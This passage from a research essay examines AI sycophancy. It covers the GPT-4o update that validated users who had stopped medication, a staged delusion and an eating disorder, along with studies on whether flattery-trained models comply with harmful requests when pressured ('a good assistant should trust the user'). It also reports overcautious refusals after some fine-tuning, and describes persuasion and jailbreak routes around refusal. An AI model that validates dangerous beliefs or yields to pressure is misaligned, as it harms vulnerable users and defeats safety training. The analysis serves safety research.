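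The harm also depends on her circumstances. The same encouragement might be fine for someone with savings to spare and a year's trading experience, so a list of forbidden sentences wouldn't catch it. To detect this kind of failure, a developer has to give the model bad plans and check whether its judgement shifts towards what the user wants to hear.

Figures in the GPT-5 system card suggest that the usual safety scores reveal little about sycophancy. On OpenAI's sycophancy evaluation, where lower is better, a late version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, a drop of almost two thirds. Yet the two models did almost equally well on tests that use known jailbreaks to extract harmful content. On prompts about non-violent crime, for example, 93.7% of GPT-4o's responses were safe, compared with 93.4% of gpt-5-main's. The models differ in many other ways and both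 safety scores are high, so this comparison can't show that sycophancy and harmful compliance are unrelated.

Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "hadn't run the right tests" and so didn't know that the model wasn't following OpenAI's goals for it. OpenAI had published those goals in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes the relevant instruction, "don't be sycophantic". The model's behaviour therefore went against OpenAI's stated intent, whatever the company's commercial incentives were.

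### What the model wrote

Most of the evidence about particular conversations comes from screenshots that users posted online. Some of these users were testing or baiting the model, and a screenshot rarely shows the earlier conversation or what was in the model's memory. The general pattern is much better attested because OpenAI confirmed it, writing that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". These behaviors all concern a user's feelings and decisions rather than help with committing a crime.

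In perhaps the most widely reported exchange, a user told ChatGPT they had stopped their "meds" and gone through a spiritual awakening. CNN (2025) reported that it answered, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, traces what seems to be the same exchange to Reddit and adds that OpenAI declined to comment on it. Both reports relied on the user's word. If the exchange is genuine, it is a clear case of validation, because the user had already stopped the medication and, as far as the reports show, didn't ask for help with anything.

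A more disturbing exchange was a deliberate test. An X account that often criticises AI companies posed to ChatGPT as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family because the family was sending radio signals through the walls. In the reply, reprinted by VentureBeat, ChatGPT thanked the user for their trust and praised them for "taking control of your own life". The model again offered validation, this time of what looked like a psychotic delusion. Because the user was pretending, the exchange doesn't document harm to anyone, but it does show how the model might have answered someone sincere. Georgetown Law's summary repeats the case without mentioning that the user made it up, which makes it sound more like evidence of actual harm.

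DeepLearning.AI's article, citing Bloomberg, describes another exchange, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder, said they embraced hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations celebrating this state. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". A person with anorexia could use these lines to keep from eating, so ChatGPT did more than approve of what the user had said. But the article doesn't mention anyone giving the same prompt to an older, less flattering version of GPT-4o, so this isn't an established case of sycophantic compliance.

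The claim about terrorism is much weaker. One account on X posted screenshots of a long exchange and said that it ended in "an open endorsement for engaging in terrorism". VentureBeat quoted this description but not the conversation. If the description is accurate, ChatGPT validated terrorism, but nothing in VentureBeat's article suggests that it helped plan an attack.

The April update is therefore good evidence that training on approval can make a deployed model validate dangerous beliefs and choices. It provides very little evidence about whether the same training makes a model more likely to help with requests like the one from the man with the payroll email.

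### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its first post, OpenAI promised to train its models away from sycophancy, let more users test models before release, and give users more control over ChatGPT's personality. It also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. That is probably better than relying on immediate thumbs-up ratings, but someone whose chatbot reinforces a delusion may be satisfied with it for months.

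OpenAI made firmer commitments in its second post. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would announce even small updates and list their known limitations, and that it planned to let volunteers test some models before launch.

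When Georgetown Law reviewed these promises in July 2025, OpenAI hadn't published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification. The GPT-5 system card gave the first substantial evidence of progress in August. OpenAI had scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, penalising the behaviour that the April update had accidentally encouraged. GPT-5 scored lower for sycophancy on fixed prompts, and in early measurements of real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o.

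These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the measure, trained against a score of this kind and reported the results itself. Months earlier, Adler had warned Goldman that a developer trying to train sycophancy away might only teach the model not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". The score could fall in that case too, unless the test also catches subtle flattery.

OpenAI has at least partly kept some of its other promises. In October 2025, it added new evaluation sets for its default model, including one on emotional reliance, and users can now choose among several personalities. It's harder to tell whether the company would hold back a popular model because its testers felt uneasy. The system card's section on sycophancy gives no score that would stop a launch. Commercial pressure also remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned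 staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end.

OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but so many users protested that the company soon restored access for paying subscribers. Some users had come to regard GPT-4o as a friend, and one man told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of suicide.

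On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had missed. The announcement doesn't mention sycophancy or safety. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had also found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. By then the company faced a group of lawsuits over suicides and breakdowns among ChatGPT users. OpenAI removed the model on schedule but, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, kept it available to developers building their own products.

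## Does a more sycophantic model help with more harmful requests?

The GPT-4o episode left open whether a model that flatters more also helps with more harmful requests. It's natural to expect that it does. If a chatbot sometimes writes a fraudulent email because it is eager to please, a less eager one should write fewer. Developers also have reason to hope so, because refusal training works from examples, and no set of examples can cover every kind of harm or every way of asking for help with it. Reducing a general weakness like sycophancy might protect against requests that nobody thought to include.

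Wang and colleagues tested this hypothesis in September 2026. Their results are evidence against the simple version, that a less sycophantic model refuses more harmful requests however users word them. The results give some support to a narrower version, that sycophancy matters when the user pressures the model to comply.

### Making a model more or less sycophantic

Wang and colleagues used three base models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with roughly 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 35B). They wanted versions of each model that differed in sycophancy and as little else as possible, so they first looked for sycophancy inside the models.

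They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into tens of thousands of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as a topic or a tone. Each model answered 1,400 prompts twice, once instructed to be sycophantic and once to be independent. The researchers picked the feature whose activity differed most, on average, between the two answers, then checked that it affected behaviour. Adding it to the 2B model's activity as the model wrote turned 87.7% of independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it turned 57.4% of sycophantic answers independent.

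They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers, mixed with 1,000 ordinary examples of following instructions, which taught the models to flatter. In other runs they used the same examples but artificially added the sycophancy feature throughout training and removed it before testing. This left the models *less* sycophantic than ordinary fine-tuning did, because training changes a model's weights only as much as it must to reproduce the example answers. When the added feature already makes the model more sycophantic, training changes the weights less, so less sycophancy remains once the feature is removed.

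A simple mathematical model in the appendix makes this more precise. Suppose matching the example answers takes 10 units of sycophancy and the model starts with none. If the researchers supply 5 units, the weights need to learn only the other 5, and the model is left with just those 5 once the researchers stop supplying theirs. If they supply −5, the weights have to learn 15. In general, supplying an amount β changes what the weights learn by −β × *w*/(*w* + ρ), where *w* is how strongly training pulls the model towards the examples and ρ is how strongly the model resists changing. The fraction is 1 when there is no resistance, as in the example, and a half when the pull and the resistance are equal.

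The method reduced sycophancy, at least at modest strengths. Wang and colleagues tested the models on 400 new prompts in which agreeing with the user conflicts with good judgement, and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another AI model, to judge the answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 35B model gave sycophantic answers to 345 of the 400 prompts. Supplying the feature during training reduced this to 131, a drop of 53.5 percentage points. Supplying the feature in reverse made all three models more sycophantic than ordinary fine-tuning did.

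### Plainly worded requests

Wang and colleagues took their 296 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a standard test of whether models refuse requests they should refuse. They left out requests that were harmless or had legitimate uses. They counted an answer as compliance if it contained any usable help, even with a warning.

The 35B model's sycophancy fell by 53.5 points, and it refused 1.7 points more often, or five more requests out of 296. The 2B model's sycophancy fell by 43.0 points, but its direct refusal rate also fell, by 7.1 points. The 9B model also became much less sycophantic and slightly less likely to refuse. Supplying the feature in reverse made all three models much more sycophantic but again had no consistent effect on direct refusal, which stayed the same in the 9B model, rose slightly in the 35B model and fell modestly in the 2B model.

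Even the small gain in direct refusal in the 35B model may have had little to do with sycophancy. As a control, the researchers repeated the training with three randomly chosen features instead of the sycophancy feature. Some of these raised direct refusal by as much or more, although at low strengths they gave much weaker control over sycophancy. Apparently, disturbing a model's activity during training can change how often it refuses, whatever the disturbance represents.

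In an earlier experiment, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to answer more warmly (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*). The warm models became more sycophantic, making 11 percentage points more errors than the originals when users stated a false belief. But they refused the plainly harmful requests in AdvBench, another standard test, at about the same rate as the originals. Ibrahim and colleagues ran AdvBench to check that their fine-tuning hadn't broken the models' safety training, so they had no reason to add emotional pressure to the harmful requests. On factual questions, though, the warm models' extra errors rose from 6.8 to 11.9 percentage points when the user expressed sadness.

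A model's refusals may be hard to change by changing its sycophancy, because the model produces the two in different ways. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, traced both inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older relative of Wang and colleagues' models. For each trait they studied a *direction*, a pattern of internal activity that rises and falls with the behaviour. When they disabled the connections that mattered most for refusal and restored only the refusal direction, the model regained 94% of its lost tendency to refuse. Sycophancy was more spread out, and one sycophancy direction accounted for less than a third of the difference between the model's behaviour under sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions.

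Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied only one model and didn't test whether changing one trait affects the other. Still, their result gives reason to doubt that a single feature captures everything we call sycophancy. The feature that Wang and colleagues chose was among the 50 that differed most between the two answers in 78% of the 35B model's pairs, but in only 48% of the 2B model's. Wang and colleagues' training reduced the flattery they measured, but it could have missed other kinds of eagerness to please that matter more for refusal.

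### Requests with pressure

A plain request may also elicit very little sycophancy. In an extreme example from *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), the model agreed with users on the test's opinion topics 93% of the time, whichever side they took, when the prompt framed the conversation as a casual chat with a friend. It agreed 5% of the time with no such framing, and 2% when the prompt told it to be an honest expert. The test didn't involve harmful requests, but using only the neutral prompt would have missed nearly all of the sycophancy.

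This is why Wang and colleagues also measured the pressure refusal rate. They wrote four short texts to add to the requests. The one about trust includes the line "A good assistant should trust the user instead of second-guessing them", which is very close to what the man with the payroll email told his chatbot. For each request, they used the same added text with every model, and they gave the models the plain and pressured versions in separate conversations.

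Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic answers cut refusal under pressure below the base models' rates by 7.8 points in the 2B model, 25.3 in the 9B model and 27.7 in the 35B model. Selected versions that had the feature supplied in training refused more often than the ordinarily fine-tuned models, by 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points respectively. The table gives the underlying rates.

| Model | Version | Direct refusal rate | Pressure refusal rate |
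|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Base | 41.9% | 65.2% |
| 2B | Sycophantic fine-tuning | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| 2B | Same, with feature supplied | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| 9B | Base | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| 9B | Sycophantic fine-tuning | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| 9B | Same, with feature supplied | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| 35B | Base | 88.9% | 91.9% |
| 35B | Sycophantic fine-tuning | 80.4% | 64.2% |
| 35B | Same, with feature supplied | 85.8% | 90.5% |

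All three base models refused more often when requests included the pressure text, which the researchers wrote to make models comply. The 2B model's refusal rate rose by 23 points. Perhaps ending a request by telling the model not to refuse makes it look more like one the model should refuse.

It therefore helps to compare the two rates within each row. After sycophantic fine-tuning, the 9B and 35B models refused about 13 and 16 points less often with the pressure text than without it. They declined some requests when users asked plainly but helped with them when users added praise or disappointment, as we would expect from sycophantic compliance. The 2B model, however, still refused more often with the pressure text than without it, so its 7.8-point loss only means that the pressure text raised refusal by less than it did before fine-tuning.

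Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal in general, even when the examples are harmless, so some of the loss may not be due to pressure. We can roughly estimate that part from the direct refusal rates, which didn't change in the 2B model and fell by 8.8 points in the 9B model and 8.4 in the 35B model. Subtracting it leaves an extra loss under pressure of about 8 points in the 2B model, 17 in the 9B and 19 in the 35B.

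The paper's most careful comparison uses only requests that the ordinary fine-tuned version and the version with the feature supplied both refused when asked plainly. For the 35B model, there were 235 of these. After the researchers added the pressure text, the ordinary version alone helped with 54 of them, and the other version alone helped with none. The counts were 29 and 2 out of 221 requests for the 9B model, and 16 and 1 out of 119 for the 2B model. Differences this lopsided are very unlikely to be due to chance.

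### Was it really sycophancy?

The difference under pressure is probably real, at least in the two larger models. It's less clear that sycophancy explains it.

All four pressure texts tell the model to answer directly, and two also tell it not to refuse. Half of the fine-tuning examples were ordinary instruction-following exercises, which could make a base model more likely to follow "do not refuse" without making it more approval-seeking. Wang and colleagues didn't test praise and orders separately. They also don't report results for a model fine-tuned only on the ordinary exercises, which would show how much of the drop in refusals came from better instruction-following.

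Supplying the feature then restored much of the lost refusal, but this doesn't settle the matter in favour of sycophancy. The researchers supplied it during the ordinary exercises as well as the sycophantic ones, so it could have interfered with what the model learned from both. They report no random-feature controls for the pressure test. The missing controls matter most for the 35B model, whose selected version used six times the strength of the version that gained 1.7 points in direct refusal. At higher strengths, random features could cut that model's sycophancy by at least as much as the chosen feature. So perhaps any strong disturbance stops the model from absorbing the fine-tuning and leaves it close to the base model, which refused 91.9% of the pressured requests. This would explain the 35B result quite well but not the 2B result, since the 2B model ended up refusing far more than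 its base version.

In the 2B model, supplying the feature at one strength lowered direct refusal by 7.1 points. At twice that strength, in the version selected for the pressure test, direct refusal was 75.7%, up from 41.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. If sycophancy controlled refusal, refusal should change more steadily with the feature's strength. The model may have become more inclined to refuse everything, but Wang and colleagues don't report whether it also turned down harmless requests. They describe the revised recipes behind their positive results as exploratory, and they used a single random seed for training, so the recoveries need repeating with settings fixed in advance.

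The feature itself may also partly represent complying with harmful requests. Of the 1,400 prompts that the researchers used to find it, 200 were harmful requests, for which the sycophantic answer was meant to comply and the independent one to keep to safety boundaries. If it does, supplying the feature during training could protect refusal directly, without relying on a general reduction in eagerness to please.

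The same worry applies to the fine-tuning examples. Wang and colleagues report in their appendix that 57 of the 400 test prompts were harmful requests, but they give no such breakdown for the 1,000 sycophantic training answers. If those followed the same mix, about 140 of them would have shown the model how to help with something harmful, and the fall in refusals would be unsurprising. However, the 2B model refused exactly as many plain requests after fine-tuning as before, which is a little hard to reconcile with training on 140 such examples.

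These doubts apply mainly to the narrow version of the hypothesis. The evidence against the simple version is stronger because it comes from two research groups using different methods. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that flatters users less will also be better at refusing harmful requests.

### Agreement in other languages

A study of 38 languages appears to point the other way. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, by Shah (not the lead author of the DeepMind paper), Singh and colleagues (2026), found that models were more sycophantic in languages that were scarce in their training data, and equally so on dangerous and harmless topics. The study tested six fairly small open models on 33 topics, ranging from technology to illegal activities.

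For each prompt, the researchers prepared two replies instead of having the models write their own. One validated the user's premise, and the other refused or disagreed. They then calculated how probable each reply was under each model, averaging the log-probability over the reply's *tokens* (the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes). A model counted as sycophantic on a prompt if the validating reply had the higher average.

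All six models favoured the validating reply more often in the languages with the least training data, such as Khmer and Lao, than in languages with plenty of it, such as Spanish. The gap ranged from 11.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model specialised in Indian languages. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the gap was 19.8 points on dangerous topics and 18.2 on neutral ones. In the worst cases, models favoured the validating reply to a dangerous prompt more than 70% of the time. Shah, Singh and colleagues conclude that current safety training offers no extra protection on dangerous topics in these languages.

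That may be true, but it doesn't show that sycophancy causes harmful compliance. The models only chose between two fixed replies, so the test is closer to a measure of validation than of help. The researchers also compared languages rather than more and less sycophantic versions of a model, and models understand some languages better than others. A model that understood neither reply and chose at random would score 50%. Averaged over all topics, the six models scored between 20.5% and 37.3% in the well-covered languages and between 35.2% and 57.2% in the scarcest ones. Much of the increase could come from models being less able to tell the two replies apart, which would also explain why the topic made so little difference.

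Scores above 70% can't come from guessing alone, but they might reflect how the test treats unfamiliar scripts. Models break words in these scripts into many more tokens, and Shah, Singh and colleagues found that this fragmentation correlated with higher sycophancy scores in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen. They think fragmentation stops the model from applying what it learned in safety training. But their score is an average over tokens, so fragmentation could also distort the measurement. Poor translation is a less likely explanation, because two bilingual volunteers per language checked the texts and mostly agreed.

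If the effect is real, the best explanation is probably that models learned to refuse mainly in English and a few other languages, and refuse less reliably in the rest. If a chatbot helped a Khmer-speaking fraudster for this reason, the problem would be a gap in its refusal training, and making it less eager to please wouldn't fix that.

### When a low score has more than one explanation

Such gaps are easy to mistake for sycophancy when a test reports only how often a model goes along with something harmful. In *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on many aspects of mental-health support. In one part, they used Cheng and colleagues' method, giving the models statements that described irresponsible or self-destructive actions and measuring how often each model declined to endorse the action. Simpsybot, a specialised counselling model, and GPT-4o-mini, a small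 general-purpose model from OpenAI, had the two lowest scores. Their scores were almost identical, but the two models performed very differently elsewhere in the benchmark.

| Test | Simpsybot | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to endorse a harmful action | 35.4% | 36.0% |
| Answered medical-exam questions on mental health correctly | 26.7% | 61.7% |
| Identified the type of crisis in a message (1 is perfect) | 0.55 | 0.94 |
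| Refused harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks | 65.2% | 82.5% |

Xiong and colleagues attribute the low scores in the first row to sycophancy. This is a reasonable guess for GPT-4o-mini, which was the best of the 12 models at identifying crises and so could probably detect that many of these actions were dangerous. It's a weaker guess for Simpsybot, which scored zero at identifying violent thoughts and may have endorsed dangerous plans partly because it didn't detect the danger. Even for GPT-4o-mini, identifying a crisis when asked to classify a message doesn't prove that it detects harm while replying to a user.

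A high refusal rate can also be misleading. MentalLLaMA, another mental-health model, refused 97.9% of the disguised harmful requests, more than every other model except GPT-5.1. But it also scored lowest of the 12 models on the medical questions, at 24.7%, so it may have refused with little understanding of what was dangerous.

Xiong and colleagues also describe the first row as a failure to refuse "explicitly harmful requests", but their formula counts how often the model endorsed an action, so the row measures validation. They could have tested whether that validation was sycophantic by also presenting each action as a stranger's. A model that condemned the stranger but reassured the user would be sycophantic, whereas one that approved of both would more likely be failing to recognise the danger.

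## Does the model recognise the harm when it complies?

A chatbot that helps with a fraud may have missed the danger, or it may have detected the danger and helped anyway. The remedy depends on which happened, because a model that misses danger needs better knowledge or judgement, and making it less eager to please might not help much. How strictly the word misalignment applies also depends on this. Shah and colleagues' broad sense of "knowingly" covers even a learned bias, but in the everyday sense a model does harm knowingly only if it recognised the harm and went ahead. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether their models recognised harm, so the evidence has to come from other studies.

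### Three possible failures

At least three failures could produce the payroll email:

- **Missed harm:** the model doesn't represent the request as harmful. Its internal activity looks much as it would for an innocent request.
- **Unused recognition:** the model represents the request as harmful, but this doesn't trigger a refusal, perhaps because refusal training never covered requests of this kind.
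- **Outweighed refusal:** the model represents the request as harmful, which pushes it towards refusing, but a pull towards accommodating the user is stronger.

Only outweighed refusal matches the usual picture of a model that recognises the harm but gives in to pressure. To tell the failures apart, researchers would have to measure signs of harm recognition and refusal separately inside the model, with and without user pressure. They would then have to make the model less eager to please and see whether it refuses.

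| Failure | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Effect of making the model less eager to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed harm | Weak | Weak | Little change |
| Unused recognition | Strong | Weak, with or without pressure | Little change |
| Outweighed refusal | Strong | Present, but too weak to prevail under pressure | Model refuses |

Real cases may not fit the table neatly, because pressure might itself cause the chatbot to miss the harm. The man's remark about trust, for example, might make his request look more innocent. The harm signal would then be strong when he asks plainly and weak when he adds the remark. He would still have got the email through flattery, and refusal rates alone couldn't distinguish this from an outweighed refusal.

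### Letters about identical drugs

In *When helpfulness backfires*, published in npj Digital Medicine, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested five models on requests that contradicted facts the models could state. They asked for a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead. The request makes no sense, since the two names refer to the same drug, as Tylenol and acetaminophen do. The researchers used 50 drugs, from very common to fairly rare. In earlier work they had found that all five models could match the brand and generic names almost perfectly.

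GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. Llama3-8B complied with 47, and Llama3-70B, the most resistant, with 29. Swapping the brand and generic names gave similar results.

Chen, Gao and colleagues then tried two additions to the prompt: permission to reject the request, and an instruction to recall how the drug names matched before answering. With permission to reject, GPT-4o rejected 31 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32, while the Llama models' responses hardly changed. With both additions, GPT-4o and GPT-4 each rejected 47 requests and correctly explained why. Llama3-70B rejected 46 and GPT-4o-mini 31. Llama3-8B also began to refuse, but in 33 cases it gave no correct reason, so it may have taken the prompt as a cue to refuse without recognising what was wrong.

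These results suggest that more than one failure was involved. Permission to refuse contains no medical information, so when permission alone led the model to refuse, it probably had the relevant fact available and had been treating the instruction as binding. But GPT-4o rejected about 16 more requests when the prompt also told it to recall the names, so in those cases it apparently hadn't used what it knew until told to. These failures are hard to separate, because permission to reject a request may also prompt a model to look for a flaw in it.

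The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B on 300 examples of rejecting such requests. On 100 new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini's rejections rose from 12 to 100, and Llama3-8B's from 30 to 99. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct reason in 79 of its rejections, and Llama3-8B in 70. The training also carried over to other pairs of equivalent names, such as writers and their pseudonyms, and hardly affected scores on general benchmarks.

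Fine-tuning also made the models refuse too many reasonable requests. Of 20 such requests, including some based on real drug recalls, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with 12. Chen, Gao and colleagues describe this as a successful balance between safety and usefulness, which seems generous given that both models refused at least a quarter of the requests.

The researchers call the original behaviour sycophancy because the models went along with a false premise they could identify. The study shows that a model can have a fact and still not use it. It's weaker evidence that the models were trying to please anyone, because the requests contained no praise or disappointment and plain obedience would explain the letters equally well. To recognise the harm, a model would have to match the two drug names and also notice that the letter contradicts the match and might mislead readers about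 their medicine. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones that reason before answering may notice the contradiction more often.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Researchers can test whether a model recognises harm while it is handling a request by measuring its internal activity. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activity at the end of the user's request, and again just before the reply, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn.

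When the model complied with a harmful request, its internal activity at the end of the request mostly resembled its activity on harmful requests that it refused. Just before the reply, its activity resembled that on harmless requests that it accepted. The pattern was reversed when the model refused harmless requests. For example, it could refuse a harmless question containing a word like "kill" even though its earlier activity resembled its activity on other harmless requests. This suggests that the early signal doesn't only detect alarming words.

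The researchers then tested what each signal does by adding it to a harmless request and asking the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. Adding the harm signal tended to flip the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal signal generally left it at "No". So the harm signal affects how the model judges a request, whereas the refusal signal mostly affects whether it declines.

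This shows that a model can recognise harm without acting on it, or comply because something outweighs its inclination to refuse, but models also often failed to recognise the harm. Zhao and colleagues turned the harm signal into a detector and applied it to harmful requests that the models had accepted. It flagged 93.9% of them in Llama 2, 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. In the two newer models, more than four in ten accepted requests didn't register as harmful by this measure. Some of those judgements may have been reasonable, because the requests came from SORRY-Bench, and Wang and colleagues excluded some of its items from their own test as harmless or legitimate. The detector's cut-off between harmful and harmless was also somewhat arbitrary.

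Results on persuasion hint at what social pressure might do. Zhao and colleagues ran the detector on harmful requests that models accepted after the requests were reworded with persuasion techniques. It flagged 41.6% of them in Llama 2, 65.0% in Llama 3 and 75.0% in Qwen2. Some persuasive wording therefore seems to work by making a request register as harmless, while several other ways around refusal mostly weakened the refusal signal and left the harm signal in place. The comparison with flattery is loose, because these rewordings change the request itself and a compliment doesn't.

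Fine-tuning gave a different result. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on examples of accepting harmful requests, the models accepted new ones too, but the harm signal barely changed. Wang and colleagues' sycophantic fine-tuning could have worked the same way, changing how the models responded to danger but not whether they detected it. Checking this would require measuring the harm signal in those models. Zhao and colleagues regard their result as an existence proof, which may not hold for much larger models.

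### Writing something harmful and recognising it

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in model weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, they looked for the weights that a model needs to write harmful answers. They collected such answers and estimated how much setting each weight to zero would reduce the likelihood of those answers. They excluded weights that were also important for ordinary tasks and zeroed the highest-scoring of the rest. These made up between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

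This tiny change sharply reduced the models' ability to produce harmful answers, even when the researchers used techniques that normally get around refusals. Changing weights identified from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful output seem to depend partly on the same weights. The models mostly kept their general abilities, but they followed instructions less well and became overcautious, for example with innocent questions about money.

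The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. They often refused to do so, and the researchers had to get past these refusals to measure the underlying abilities. Damaging the models' ability to produce harmful content left their ability to refuse largely intact, and vice versa. Further training on harmful examples restored much of the lost output, which suggests that the models had kept the knowledge.

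For the payroll email, this means that a model's ability to write a fraudulent message and its ability to recognise the fraud probably depend on largely different weights. A fluent fraudulent email therefore doesn't show whether the chatbot recognised the fraud. Orgad and colleagues note that their method shows which weights are necessary for harmful output, not which are sufficient. They also didn't vary a model's tendency to seek approval, so their results can't distinguish cases where the model recognised the harm but didn't use that recognition from cases where approval-seeking outweighed its tendency to refuse.

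Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, describe a compatible sequence in models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, in which early layers register that a prompt is harmful and late layers determine the response. They ran pairs of nearly identical harmful and harmless prompts, copied activity from the harmless run into the harmful one, and measured how far the model's prediction of the next word moved towards the harmless case. This is weaker evidence than Orgad and colleagues' because a model that refuses the harmful prompt also predicts different words. Some of the effect in late layers may therefore come from refusal rather than from producing harmful content.

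### Does a sycophantic model register the error?

None of these experiments on harm varied whether the user wanted the model to agree. Studies of factual sycophancy did, and their findings about what happens inside the model differ somewhat.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, distinguishes "blind agreement", in which the model can't tell that the user is wrong, from cases where it detects the error but agrees anyway. Across twelve open models, many of the same attention heads (components that move information between words) responded to false statements both in isolation and when a user asserted them. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, but only changed the model's accuracy in judging statements from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to help the model resist a mistaken user, but it can still judge facts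 about as well without them.

Training can change the behaviour while leaving this mechanism mostly intact. Meta's Llama 3.3 has the same base weights as Llama 3.1 but newer post-training. In the 70-billion-parameter models, sycophantic agreement fell from 39% in Llama 3.1 to 3.5% in Llama 3.3, while the overlap between the two sets of heads changed little.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) give a partly rival account in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They used questions that a model answered correctly by itself but got wrong after the user suggested a wrong answer. At around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to influence the position where the answer forms, several layers before the model settled on an answer. Attention heads that normally retrieve the right answer retrieved the user's instead. On this account, the model may never retrieve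 the right answer, so there is nothing to override. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the right answer that the model had already given.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Pandey asks whether the model registers that the user's claim is false, while Chen, Ying and colleagues ask whether it retrieves the correct alternative. Someone can doubt that Sydney is Australia's capital without recalling Canberra. If harmful requests work similarly, a false cover story might redirect the model's judgement early, whereas a user's disappointment alone might suppress a refusal that had already begun to form. This is speculation, since neither study tested harmful requests.

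Findings about one kind of sycophancy may also not carry over to another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained detectors on either factual or opinion sycophancy and tested them on the other kind. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, performance fell by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma-3-12B. The two kinds may therefore share much more of their internal mechanism in Gemma than in Llama.

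The pull towards agreement could be easier to track in models that write out their reasoning. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that internal activity at the end of each reasoning sentence can predict how strongly the model leans towards the user's wrong answer. A similar measurement on harmful requests could show whether a model leans towards refusal at first and then moves away from it.

### What counts as knowing

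Several of these papers use words such as "know" and "belief" for signals researchers can read from a model's activity, but these signals don't show that the model is aware of anything. Pandey, whose title says that models "know they're wrong", explains that the paper uses "lying" in a mechanistic sense and makes no claim about intent.

They also don't show that the model used the information, because a detector can find a harm signal that had no effect on the reply. Zhao and colleagues showed that the signal can change what a model does. When they added it to harmless requests, without asking about harm, Llama 3 refused as many as 94% of them. In the other two models, adding it caused far fewer refusals than adding the refusal signal did. But a signal that can cause refusals may still have had little influence on a particular reply, especially one in which the model complied.

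It's also unclear how much the harm signal represents. Researchers find it by comparing lists of harmful and harmless requests, so it might partly reflect which topics the model has learned to treat as forbidden. A person who knows the payroll email is harmful understands that a particular woman may lose her savings. The model may understand harm in this way too, but a strong harm signal doesn't show that it does.

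Even with these limits, researchers could learn much more about sycophantic compliance from these measurements than from refusal rates. They could start with the requests that Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned 35B model refused when asked plainly but helped with under pressure. If the model's harm signal stayed strong under pressure, a failure to recognise the harm probably wouldn't explain why it complied. If the signal collapsed, the pressure would have changed how the model assessed the request, so it would be wrong to say that the model knew the request was harmful but wanted to please.

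## What happens when a chatbot validates a delusion?

The man with the payroll email meant to hurt someone and asked for help. In what newspapers call "AI psychosis", the user typically intends no harm and may only want an opinion. He tells a chatbot that God has chosen him, or that he has found a hidden law of physics, and it agrees. He hasn't misused the chatbot, and refusal training offers little protection because he hasn't made a dangerous request.

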